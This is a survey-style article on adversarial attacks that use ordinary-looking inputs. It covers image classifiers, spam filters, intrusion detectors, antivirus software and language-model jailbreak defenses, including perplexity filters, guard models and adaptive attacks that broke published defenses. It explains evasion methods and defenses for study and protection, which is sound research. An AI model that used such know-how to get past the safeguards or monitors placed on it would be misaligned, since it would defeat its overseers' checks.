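# Attacks on AI Systems That Use Ordinary-Looking Inputs

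## What makes an attack look ordinary

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses to make an AI system fail. Researchers were already studying such inputs in 2004, when they looked at spam written to get past email filters. From about 2013, much of the work turned to image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "dog" or "shovel" to a picture. Many known attacks leave signs of tampering, such as computed noise over a photograph or a string of gibberish at the end of a question. In attacks without such signs, the attacker submits a clean photograph, plays a legal move in a game, writes a poem or sends a routine email, and the system still fails. These attacks target a finished system while it is in use. Corrupting the data a system learns from is a separate subject.

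A photograph that fools a classifier can look ordinary because the change to it is too small to see, or because nobody changed it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a picture that the classifier GoogLeNet had labelled correctly. No colour value moved by more than about one of the 256 steps in an ordinary digital image, so the picture looked the same to a person. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a survey that reprints the image, notes that the label changed from "panda" to "gibbon". In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected unaltered photographs. One standard classifier of the time labelled about 2% of them correctly, while people managed roughly 90%.

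### Small changes and free choice

The altered panda comes from a perturbation attack: an attack that adds a small, bounded change to an input the system handled correctly. Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its true label and $f(x)$ for the system's answer. The attacker starts where $f(x) = y$ and looks for a change $d$ such that

$$f(x+d) \neq y \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert d \rVert \leq e.$$

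The double bars stand for the size of the change, and $e$ is the limit on it. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single colour value. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the field's slow progress, gives 8/255 as a typical limit. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so this means that none may change by more than eight steps. Other measures count the altered pixels or add up the squared changes across the picture. All of these measures match only roughly what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is a huge change by any of them, but hardly anyone would see it.

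Such small changes matter because the attacker computes them to add up. Suppose one part of a classifier multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who changes every input by $e$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by $e \times m \times n$. This total grows with $n$ even though each input changes only slightly, and a photograph has many thousands of colour values. With random noise of the same strength, the increases and decreases in the sum mostly cancel out.

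*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image $x$ that looks realistic to people and for which $f(x) \neq o(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the classifier's label and $o(x)$ is the label people give. The attacker need not start from an existing image or keep changes within a limit. Successful perturbations like the panda meet this definition, as do the unaltered photographs. So would a stop sign that an attacker made from scratch, in another font and a smaller size, if drivers still recognised it but the classifier did not.

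The wider definition is harder to apply because somebody has to establish $o(x)$. Song and colleagues showed each image to five paid workers and took the majority answer. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter rule for a contest on telling birds from bicycles, in which an attacker's picture counts only if all the human judges agree on what it shows. Establishing $o(x)$ is harder still for text. As Rando and colleagues point out, "harmful" has no formal definition, so whether a model answered a request correctly is a matter of judgement.

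The bounded version avoids these problems, which is largely why researchers took it up first. If $d$ is small enough, $x+d$ keeps the label of $x$, so a computer can score thousands of attacks without a person checking the labels, and laboratories can compare their scores. The limit also defines exactly which changes count, so a defender can sometimes prove that none of them alters the answer. Researchers call such a defense certified.

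*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, discusses the purpose of the small-change problem. It reports that Goodfellow and his 2014 co-authors intended it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. According to the paper, the best solutions did not. Rando and colleagues still considered the toy problem largely unsolved in 2025. They treat resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for security, which seems fair, since a system that withstands a faint pattern may still fail on a clean photograph.

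A real attacker has no reason to stay within the limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service in which an attacker would need a change that nobody could detect, and found no compelling case. A popular example in the literature was a stop sign with subtle markings that a self-driving car misreads. Knocking the sign over is easier and takes no knowledge of machine learning. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture, or film a television screen, to get past copyright detection, and their viewers tolerate the visible changes. The simplest attack is the one Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs and waits for a mistake. Several defenses against small changes raised the error rate on unaltered inputs, so they made this attack easier.

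Limiting how far an attacker may change an input makes little sense for language models. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) observe in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that nobody checks these models' inputs by eye, so an attacker gains little by making a change invisible. Rando and colleagues also object in principle. The right label for a picture depends on the picture, so it makes sense to require that an attacker leave a cat recognisable as a cat. But a model that should never give harmful help should refuse however the request is worded. A jailbreak, which is a request worded to get help that a model was trained to refuse, therefore has no natural starting point from which to measure the change.

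### Three senses of "ordinary"

Even without the limit, an attacker still has to get the input past any checks before it reaches the system. Gilmer and colleagues describe people on a banned list who must pass both a face-recognition camera and a security guard. They can use any disguise that looks to the guard like a real, mostly uncovered face. If software replaces the guard, the disguise has to pass the software's check instead. Checks differ in what they test, and "ordinary" has three meanings that are easy to confuse.

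An input is *valid under the rules* when the system's specification permits it, as with a legal move in a board game or a real date in a booking form's date field. It is *statistically typical* when it resembles the inputs the system usually receives, as with a question to a chatbot in fluent English. It is *harmless in apparent meaning* when a reader taking it at face value would find nothing wrong with it, as with a polite question about pruning roses.

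These properties come apart easily:

- A chess player who marches the king to the middle of the board in the opening breaks no rule, but hardly any game between strong players starts that way. The moves are valid and statistically odd. (The attacks that beat superhuman Go programs also consist entirely of legal moves.)
- A fluent, correctly spelled request for help in burgling a neighbour's house is typical as English and plainly harmful in meaning.
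- "This film is goodd" is harmless, and the doubled letter makes it a statistical oddity.
- A courteous request to book a table for 31 February reads like any other message, and the calendar rules it out.

An input's apparent meaning depends on how much of the conversation the checker sees. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) describes attackers who divide a harmful goal over several turns of a conversation. Each message may be harmless alone, and the purpose shows only when someone reads them together. A check on single messages can therefore pass text that a check on the whole conversation flags, and both results can be correct for the text that was checked.

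### How a system fails on an ordinary input

The usual explanation is that a classifier learns whatever patterns give right answers on its training examples. Training doesn't distinguish the pattern its designers intended from one that merely tends to accompany it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call the accompanying pattern a shortcut feature. It works on new examples from the same source as the training data but fails on examples that differ systematically from them. One classifier recognised cows well only when they stood on grass. Another detected pneumonia on X-rays partly by identifying the hospital from a metal token and using how common pneumonia was there.

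A toy experiment in the same paper isolates the effect. A small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when position no longer predicted shape.

A shortcut becomes a security problem when somebody can separate it from the thing it usually accompanies. Suppose a shop trains an image classifier at its self-service till to tell cherries from cheaper grapes. In the training photographs, 98% of cherry boxes are brown cardboard and 98% of grape boxes are clear plastic. The classifier learns to recognise the box instead of the fruit, but nobody notices because it scores 98% on the training photographs and about the same on new ones from the same shop. Then a shopper tips cherries into a plastic box and pays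 for grapes. The photograph is genuine, plastic boxes of fruit cross the till all day, and a cashier would see the cherries at a glance.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to measure this. In the shop example, the label $y$ is $+1$ for cherries and $-1$ for grapes, and the feature $g(x)$ is $+1$ for cardboard and $-1$ for plastic. The average of $y \cdot g(x)$ measures how useful the feature is. Here it is $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$, close to the maximum of 1. The same average, taken after an attacker has altered every input as harmfully as they can, measures how robust the feature is. A shopper can always pick the wrong box, so the product is always $-1$, and the average is too. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful but non-robust when the first average is clearly positive and the second is below zero.

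"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" draws its main evidence from an experiment on images. The researchers slightly altered training pictures so that a classifier gave each one a wrong label, then used those wrong labels to train a new classifier. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. The new classifier, trained only on these pictures, still did well on unaltered test pictures, so the faint patterns must have carried real information about the classes.

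The account is well supported for image classifiers, but it does not explain every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly use such features and appear to come from blind spots in a particular set of model weights. For unaltered photographs, *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) proposes a more specific shortcut, in which the classifier relies on surface texture and the photograph contains a texture it strongly associates with some other object. Whether game-playing programs and language models fail for the same sort of reason has to be determined case by case.

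### Perplexity, detectors and adaptive attackers

Many automatic checks on text use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model handles text as tokens, chunks of about a word or less, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

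If a model assigns a probability of 1/10 to each token in a text, the text's perplexity is 10. A four-token phrase with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 has a perplexity of about 2.8. Replacing the last token with one that had a probability of 1/1000 raises the perplexity to about 11. A single strange token would have less effect in a long, fluent passage.

Perplexity measures how typical a text is, so fluent text scores low whatever it means. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the perplexity of three sentences under GPT-2, an early language model. "This film is good" scores 137 and "This film is bad" scores 237, although they mean opposite things. The misspelled "This film is goodd" scores 1,045.

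An anomaly detector flags inputs unlike those a system normally receives. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) describes one for computer security, in which a language model learns from normal log entries, the records a computer keeps of its own activity. The detector flags any new entry whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. The paper states its key assumption that entries left by an attack differ from normal ones in vocabulary, syntax or sequence. Perplexity filters for chatbots rely on a similar assumption about prompts, which holds less well when an attack is fluent. Even computer-optimised attacks can remain fluent, according to *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026).

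Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags. Jain and colleagues found that a perplexity filter flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, which they considered untenable. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) set their own filter's threshold to allow a rate of 1% in tests on Google's Gemini models, which is still 10,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. The rate also depends on which harmless inputs the tester picks. Another detector in the same tests wrongly flagged 31% of them with one Gemini model and 82% with another. Shi and colleagues suspect these rates were high because the test set consisted of spam emails, which probably resembled material the detector had learned to catch.

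That detector was a guard model, which labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Guard models respond to what a text appears to mean, so they can flag a fluent request that a perplexity filter would pass. But each check requires another model run. Alshaalan and Rodrigues placed a statistical detector that needs little compute in front of Llama Guard and cut the number of calls to it by 17 to 22% on mostly harmless traffic. An attacker may also write text meant to manipulate the guard model itself.

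How well each of these checks works depends on whether the attacker knows about it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. An ordinary-looking attack need not be adaptive. Pratap and colleagues tested defenses with 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources, none of them tuned to the defense in place. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks, which are a harder test, to break 12 published defenses. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) was above 90% for most of these defenses, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

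## Malware and spam padded with harmless text

Computer-security researchers studied attacks designed around a known detector long before large language model chatbots appeared. One early target was the intrusion detector, a program that monitors a computer for signs of a break-in. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, showed how an intruder can hide harmful actions among harmless ones, and called this a mimicry attack. Attackers later used much the same idea to get spam past email filters, and in 2019 a security firm used it to get malicious programs past a machine-learned antivirus product. In each case, the attacker keeps the harmful part and adds material that the detector associates with normal use.

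### Mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors

Wagner and Soto studied pH, an anomaly detector that monitors system calls. System calls are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or send data. During training, pH stores the sequences of six consecutive calls that a program makes in normal use. Later, it counts the sequences it has not stored. As the count rises, pH slows the program down and alerts the administrator.

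The weakness is visible in a simpler detector that stores pairs of system calls. If the normal pairs are open–read, read–write and write–close, an intruder who opens a file and immediately writes to it produces the unknown pair open–write. If the intruder adds a read in between and ignores the result, the pairs are open–read and read–write, which are both normal. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call can serve as filler. A call with an invalid argument usually fails without doing anything, and no detector they knew of checked whether calls succeeded.

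They also turned the search for filler into a calculation. Let $A$ be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm, and let $M$ be the set of sequences that achieve the intruder's goal, with any amount of filler. A mimicry attack exists exactly when

$$A \cap M \neq \emptyset,$$

that is, when at least one sequence belongs to both sets. For a detector like pH, a computer could check this in less than a second.

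Wagner and Soto searched for an undetectable version of a published attack on a file server. They found none at first, because the attack used three kinds of call that the server never made in normal use. They then rewrote the attack to do comparable harm with eight calls that the server did make. This time, the search produced a sequence of more than 100 calls that contained all eight and caused no mismatch. A second, stricter detector also accepted it. Wagner and Soto did not run the finished attack on a protected machine, and they tried only one attack on one server program. They concluded that the risk was real but they could not judge its size.

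### Good words in spam

A good word attack adds words typical of legitimate email to a spam message. It works against filters that add up evidence word by word. A common type, called naive Bayes, computes roughly this score for a message with words $w_1, \ldots, w_n$:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{legitimate})}.$$

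The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word then raises the score if it is more frequent in spam than in legitimate mail, and lowers the score if it is less frequent. The filter blocks any message whose score exceeds a threshold. The table gives invented figures for four words.

| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate mail with the word | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
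| pills | 8% | 1% | +2.08 |
| discount | 10% | 2% | +1.61 |
| meeting | 1% | 4% | −1.39 |
| attached | 2% | 6% | −1.10 |

Suppose the threshold is 2 and spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the first term is zero. A message containing "pills" and "discount" scores 3.69, and the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 2.30, which is still above the threshold. Adding "attached" as well lowers it to 1.20, and the filter lets the message through with its advertisement for pills unchanged.

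In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam past each of two filters. They trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other, a maximum entropy filter, also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both filters to a false-positive rate of 10%, which they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes.

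An attacker with no access to the filter has to guess which words to add. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be caught, because spammers already used them so often that they had become a sign of spam. Words common in ordinary English helped, but the attack needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked far better. With the best word list for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

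An attacker who can send test messages and see which ones arrive needs even fewer words. After 3,000 to 4,300 test messages on average, 59 words were enough against naive Bayes and 20 against maximum entropy. With more than 60,000 test messages, the numbers fell to 29 and 9. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on normal mail, where it missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it gave some words very large weights, so an attacker who found those words needed fewer of them.

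Lowd and Meek doubted that a filter could stop the attack by looking for lists of unrelated words, because a spammer can search the internet for real paragraphs rich in words the filter associates with legitimate mail. They found only frequent retraining effective. In their harshest test, the attack reduced the amount of blocked spam by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99.9% for maximum entropy. After retraining on messages that contained the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. Words that spammers overuse soon stop counting as signs of legitimate mail, but the defender has to retrain faster than spammers can find new ones.

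### Video-game text in malicious programs

BlackBerry Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify program files as malicious or benign. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, got past it with text from a video game. The product converted each file into 7,000 numerical features and computed a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign). Many features depended on strings, pieces of readable text stored in a file. Strings are easy to add because text placed at the end of a program file does not change what the program does.

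Skylight still had to find strings that counted in a file's favour. The product treated a short list of program families as exceptions, including a popular online game. Skylight guessed that the product's maker had retrained the main model to accept this game, and that the game's text now made files score as more harmless. Skylight extracted the text from its own copy of the game and appended it to malicious files. The score of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, rose from −852 to +999.

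The method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019. In a larger test, Skylight added the text several times to each of 384 malicious files, and the product marked 340 of them (88.54%) as benign. The CERT Coordination Center's public notice about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports that BlackBerry Cylance's internal tests gave a success rate of 50% and that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

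Although a hacking tool full of text from a game is an unusual file, each string from the game was typical of harmless files. Enough of these strings outweighed the evidence of harm, as "meeting" and "attached" did in the spam example. The CERT Coordination Center described the flaw as an instance of a common weakness in machine learning, in which a model relies too heavily on specific details.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that it was a universal bypass, saying that the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. Skylight had also run altered files on virtual machines protected by the product, and none of its components stopped them. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports that Skylight had published its findings, with some details withheld, before the company could prepare a patch.

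BlackBerry Cylance began distributing a fix within days. The fix added checks for tampering to the software that extracts features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company said it had fully fixed the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's strings from working, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. In September 2019 Skylight reported that its method still worked on the home edition, but it had been unable to check the business edition.

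### Code scanners and network monitors in 2026

In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 on 5,000 pieces of code with known security flaws. They renamed variables, added comments or inserted code that never runs. These edits were designed to preserve the code's meaning, but for the main attacks a computer optimized the inserted text to mislead a model. For five of the six models, at least one edit hid 87% or more of the flaws the model had originally found. For GPT-5-mini, the figure was 44%.

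Most of the effect came from optimizing the text. In one comparison, optimized text in comments hid 91.5% of the flaws, while random text of the same length hid 13.2%. The edited code is valid in its programming language but not statistically typical, since the optimized strings often look unnatural.

*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) attacked neural networks that classify network traffic as normal or malicious. An algorithm with full access to the target classifier optimized changes to numerical summaries of traffic, while a generative model kept the results close to real data. In one test, a detector of adversarial examples scored 0.9985 against a standard attack but only 0.50 against NetDiffuser, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The realism made the attack less effective. NetDiffuser lowered the traffic classifier's accuracy from 89% to 66%, while the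 standard attack lowered it to 16%.

### Repairs and their costs

Padding works only if added material can lower suspicion. A monotone classifier rules this out. If a file or message $x'$ has all the features of $x$ and possibly some more, its suspicion score $s$ must satisfy

$$s(x') \geq s(x).$$

In the spam example, the filter would give "meeting" and "attached" a weight of zero, so the padded message would still score 3.69. A pharmacist's note to a colleague about a meeting on discount pills, with the agenda attached, would get the same score, because the harmless words no longer count in its favour. To let such notes through, the operator has to raise the threshold, which also lets some spam through.

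Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, tested a monotone classifier on more than a million program files. It detected 62% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. This detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features. Incer and colleagues call this loss the cost of security.

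Later work suggests that monotone detectors can lose much less accuracy on unaltered files. *More Is Never Less* (2026) describes a malware detector called MalSets, which combines evidence by taking maximums instead of sums. The maximum of 5, −3 and −3 is 5, and including more numbers can't lower it, whereas their sum is −1. The final stage of MalSets is monotone, but the earlier stage that interprets the features doesn't have to be. The detector kept the robustness of earlier monotone models and reached state-of-the-art accuracy on unaltered files.

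*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies the same principle to a program's behavior. It proposes models that process the log of a running program, where each new line can raise the estimated probability of malware but never lower it. Adding harmless calls would not help an attacker evade such a model, provided that the harmful calls raise the estimate enough for detection.

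Monotone classifiers protect only against additions. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) points out that an attacker can still fool them by removing features associated with malware. Spammers already did something similar when they wrote "vi@gra" to hide a word that filters had learned. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) therefore recommends using either a monotone classifier with only features that an attacker can increase but not decrease, or any classifier with features that are hard to change at all.

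Microsoft uses monotone models in its Defender antivirus service, alongside models specialised in particular file types and features. Microsoft gives the example of LockerGoga, ransomware that attackers had signed with a certificate from a trusted authority. A valid certificate normally suggests that a file is safe, but the monotone models ignored it and could still identify the attack.

For program code, a scanner can delete material that has no effect when the program runs. Sun and colleagues removed comments and compiler instructions before scanning, which stopped all the edits that relied on them. Renaming variables and adding unreachable code worked as well as before. They also tried adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. For one model, the success rate of new attacks using comments fell from 42% to 0.16%, but the rate for renamed variables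 rose from 43% to 90%. The share of flaws the model found in unaltered code also fell, from 31% to 25%.

Antivirus companies can also run a suspicious file and observe what it does. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how the company opens new files in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records changes to files and settings and connections to other computers. Appended text that the program never uses doesn't show up in these records. But running a file takes time. Protection against the Bad Rabbit ransomware took 14 minutes, which may be too late for someone who has already opened the file. Unit 42's *Defeating BazarLoader Anti-Analysis Techniques* reports that malware authors also build in ways to slow the analysis. Defenders therefore have to keep updating their sandboxes too.

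## Images that fool classifiers without visible tampering

An image classifier works only from the picture, so an attacker just needs a picture that people label one way and the classifier labels another. To get such pictures, researchers have generated images from scratch, recoloured existing photographs, searched large collections of unaltered photographs, and changed the light falling on real road signs.

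### Generating a picture from scratch

Song and colleagues used a generator, a neural network that turns a label $y$ and a list of random numbers $z$, called the latent code, into a picture $g(z,y)$. If the label is "3", different codes give 3s in different handwriting. The generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real ones. After training, the attacker keeps the label fixed and searches for a code whose picture the target classifier misclassifies.

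The search starts from a random code $z_0$ and looks for a code that makes this sum small:

$$L(z) = -\log p(t \mid g(z,y)) + a\,D(z,z_0) - b\,\log c(y \mid g(z,y)).$$

In the first term, $p$ is the target classifier's confidence in the wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants. The term falls as this confidence rises. $D$ grows when the code moves more than a small distance from $z_0$. Without this penalty, every search might end at the same picture. In the last term, $c$ is a separate classifier's confidence in the intended label, so the term penalises pictures that stop looking like a 3. The constants $a$ and $b$ weight the last two terms. Song and colleagues argue that small changes to the code can be enough to fool the classifier, as small changes to pixels can, because the attacker chooses them so that their effects add up.

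The attack was tested on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers, and celebrity faces that a classifier sorted into female and male. All three target classifiers had gone through adversarial training on small perturbations.

| Pictures | Accuracy on original pictures | Success of small perturbations | Success of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
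| House numbers | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The last two columns are only roughly comparable because the two attacks had different goals. The small perturbations succeeded if they caused any wrong label, while each generated picture had to get one particular wrong label.

A generated picture counted as a success only if the paid workers' majority answer was the intended label. The workers could also answer that a picture showed nothing legitimate. Their majority answer was right for 99.6% of real handwritten digits, so they were reliable judges of these simple images.

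The attack depends heavily on access to the target. Song and colleagues tested the valid pictures that had fooled the digit classifier on a network of the same design without adversarial training, which labelled 95.1% of them correctly. Adding faint noise to the generated pictures made them fool other classifiers more often, and the worst-affected classifier mislabelled 37% of them.

### Why certificates do not help

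Song and colleagues also attacked two certified digit classifiers. The certificates guaranteed that changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could fool one classifier on at most 35.0% of the dataset's pictures and the other on at most 5.8%. The attacks, which used generated pictures, succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively.

The certificates remain true all the same. For a given picture $x$, a certificate establishes that

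$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \leq 0.1.$$

The certificate covers only pictures very close to $x$. Suppose $x$ is a handwritten 7 and a new picture shows the same 7 one pixel further to the right. Some pixels along the edges of the stroke switch between black and white, a change of about 1, which is ten times the limit. The certificate for $x$ therefore doesn't cover the new picture, although any reader would call it a 7. A certificate for the new picture wouldn't necessarily help either. If the classifier labels it a 2, the certificate may show only that all its close neighbours are also labelled 2.

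A defender could try to certify a larger distance, but large enough pixel changes can turn a 7 into a 1 or a grey smear. The classifier should then change its answer, so guaranteeing that the answer stays the same would force it to misclassify the image.

An attacker could also exceed the limit by adding stronger noise. Song and colleagues raised the noise until it fooled the two classifiers about as often as their own generated digits did. They then showed people an adversarial picture beside a real one and asked which was artificial. People were right 92.9% and 87.6% of the time for the noisy pictures, and 76.8% and 78.2% of the time for the generated digits. The generated digits were therefore harder to spot, but people still did better than the 50% expected from guessing.

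### Changing colours and textures

Image generators of that period worked poorly on complex photographs. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) edited existing photographs instead. The changes were large when measured pixel by pixel, but the researchers tried to keep them plausible.

The colour attack uses a network that colours black-and-white photographs. The network takes the brightness of every pixel and a few hints, which are patches of colour at chosen places, and fills in the rest. The attacker adjusts the hints and their positions until the target classifier gives the wrong label. To keep the colours realistic, the attack first estimates how uncertain the network's colour prediction is in each part of the image. The uncertainty is high for an umbrella, which could be almost any colour, and low for a road, which is nearly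 always grey. The attack takes its starting hints from the true colours of the places with the lowest uncertainty, so those places change little.

The texture attack borrows surface patterns from another photograph, preferably one that belongs to the wrong class and already resembles the original. It describes texture by how often pairs of visual features occur together:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,H_j(p).$$

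$F_i(p)$ and $H_j(p)$ are the strengths of two features at position $p$, measured in neighbouring layers of an image network. $G$ sums their products over the whole picture, so it records that stripes and a certain roughness occur together but not where. The attack nudges the original photograph towards the other picture's values of $G$ while also nudging it towards the wrong label.

Both attacks succeeded at least 97.9% of the time against three standard classifiers when the attacker had full access to the target. Bhattad and colleagues also attacked a captioning program and got it to write "cat sitting" instead of "stop sign".

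When Bhattad and colleagues let the colouring network itself change freely, the results looked unnatural but followed a pattern. The network tinted a whole picture green to get it classified as a golf cart, and made the road blue to get a car classified as a tench, a kind of fish. Photographs of golf carts usually include grass and those of tench usually include water, so the classifiers had probably learned to use these colours as shortcut features, like the brown cardboard in the cherry example.

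Bhattad and colleagues then ran pictures made to fool one classifier, ResNet-50, through several defenses. The first three columns below show the percentage of pictures that still got a wrong label. For the last column, workers saw an altered and an original photograph side by side for three seconds and picked the realistic one.

| Attack | After JPEG compression | Larger classifier, ordinary training | Larger classifier, adversarial training | Altered picture chosen as realistic |
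|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard small perturbation | 12.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 50.6% |
| Colour, most freedom | 52.3% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 42.7% |
| Colour, least freedom | 38.2% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 47.6% |
| Texture | 32.9% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 43.3% |

JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, removed most of the small perturbations but left many of the colour changes, which are smooth and cover large areas. Adversarial training seems to have helped against the texture attack, which alters fine detail, but not against the colour attack. The low success rates against the larger classifiers don't show that they are safe, since the attacker designed all these pictures to fool a different model. An adaptive attack would probably fool them more often.

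The attacker also pays for realism. Fewer free colours made the pictures more convincing and, after compression, less effective.

### Diffusion models

More recent attacks often use diffusion models, the technology behind many current image generators. A diffusion model learns by adding noise to pictures in many steps and training a network to reverse the process. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) explains how an attacker can make small changes to a half-finished picture, which the model's remaining steps turn into realistic content. A change that would have been a speck of noise in the finished picture might become a fold in a curtain.

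*Hiding in Plain Sight* uses the technique protectively, to stop vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, from identifying where somebody took a photograph. The "attacker" here is the person who wants to keep the location private.

There is less research on diffusion attacks against vision-language models than the number of papers suggests. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, lists ten and finds that most use the diffusion model only to draw pictures for some other attack. HADES, for example, draws a scene with a diffusion model and adds computed noise to the pixels, but optimises only the noise against the target. In IDEATOR, a vision-language model proposes ideas for jailbreaks and a diffusion model illustrates them. The survey names AdvDiffVLM as the first attack on commercial vision-language models that steers the diffusion process itself.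 Success rates for "diffusion attacks" therefore don't all measure the same thing, and some may have little to do with how realistic the picture is.

### Do the pictures really look natural?

A common objection to this research is that many of the pictures are ambiguous or plainly fake. If people can't tell what a picture shows, the classifier hasn't made a clear mistake. The objection is partly valid even for handwritten digits. When Song and colleagues generated 1s to fool the two certified classifiers, workers recognised only 48% and 57% of them as 1s. The published success rates already exclude the images workers didn't recognise, so this objection doesn't undermine them.

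Early evidence on whether people notice these alterations was weak. Bhattad and colleagues concluded from results such as 47.6% that workers had a hard time telling the pictures apart. But a small or noisy study can miss a real difference, so failing to find a clear one doesn't prove that there is none.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, ran a stricter test. They collected ratings from 346 people, each of whom judged 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passed only if the data showed that the two average ratings lay within 0.2 of each other:

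$$\lvert \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{altered}} \rvert \leq 0.2.$$

The standard was not perfection. In the first experiment, even real photographs had an average rating of only 0.92.

All six attacks failed the test. Three changed colours, including the colour attack by Bhattad and colleagues and *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which picks colours from a library of realistic ones. The other three used diffusion models, a newer technology. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, also consistently flagged the altered pictures from four of the six attacks.

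Two features of the study made it hard for the attacked images to pass as unedited. The target classifier had been adversarially trained against small changes, so the attacks had to make larger changes than an ordinary classifier would have required. The participants had also just practised telling edited photographs from real ones and knew to look for edits, whereas someone scrolling past a picture would be less alert. The results are still evidence against any claim that these pictures are statistically typical. An altered photograph can be easy to label and still look odd, and a moderator or a program that looks for oddness may catch it.

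### Photographs that nobody altered

An attacker can fool a classifier with real, unaltered photographs. ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2019, contains 7,500 of them from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where people upload and label pictures of wildlife. Hendrycks and colleagues ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph, and discarded the photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same misclassification could appear, and graduate students then chose clear pictures of a single object by hand.

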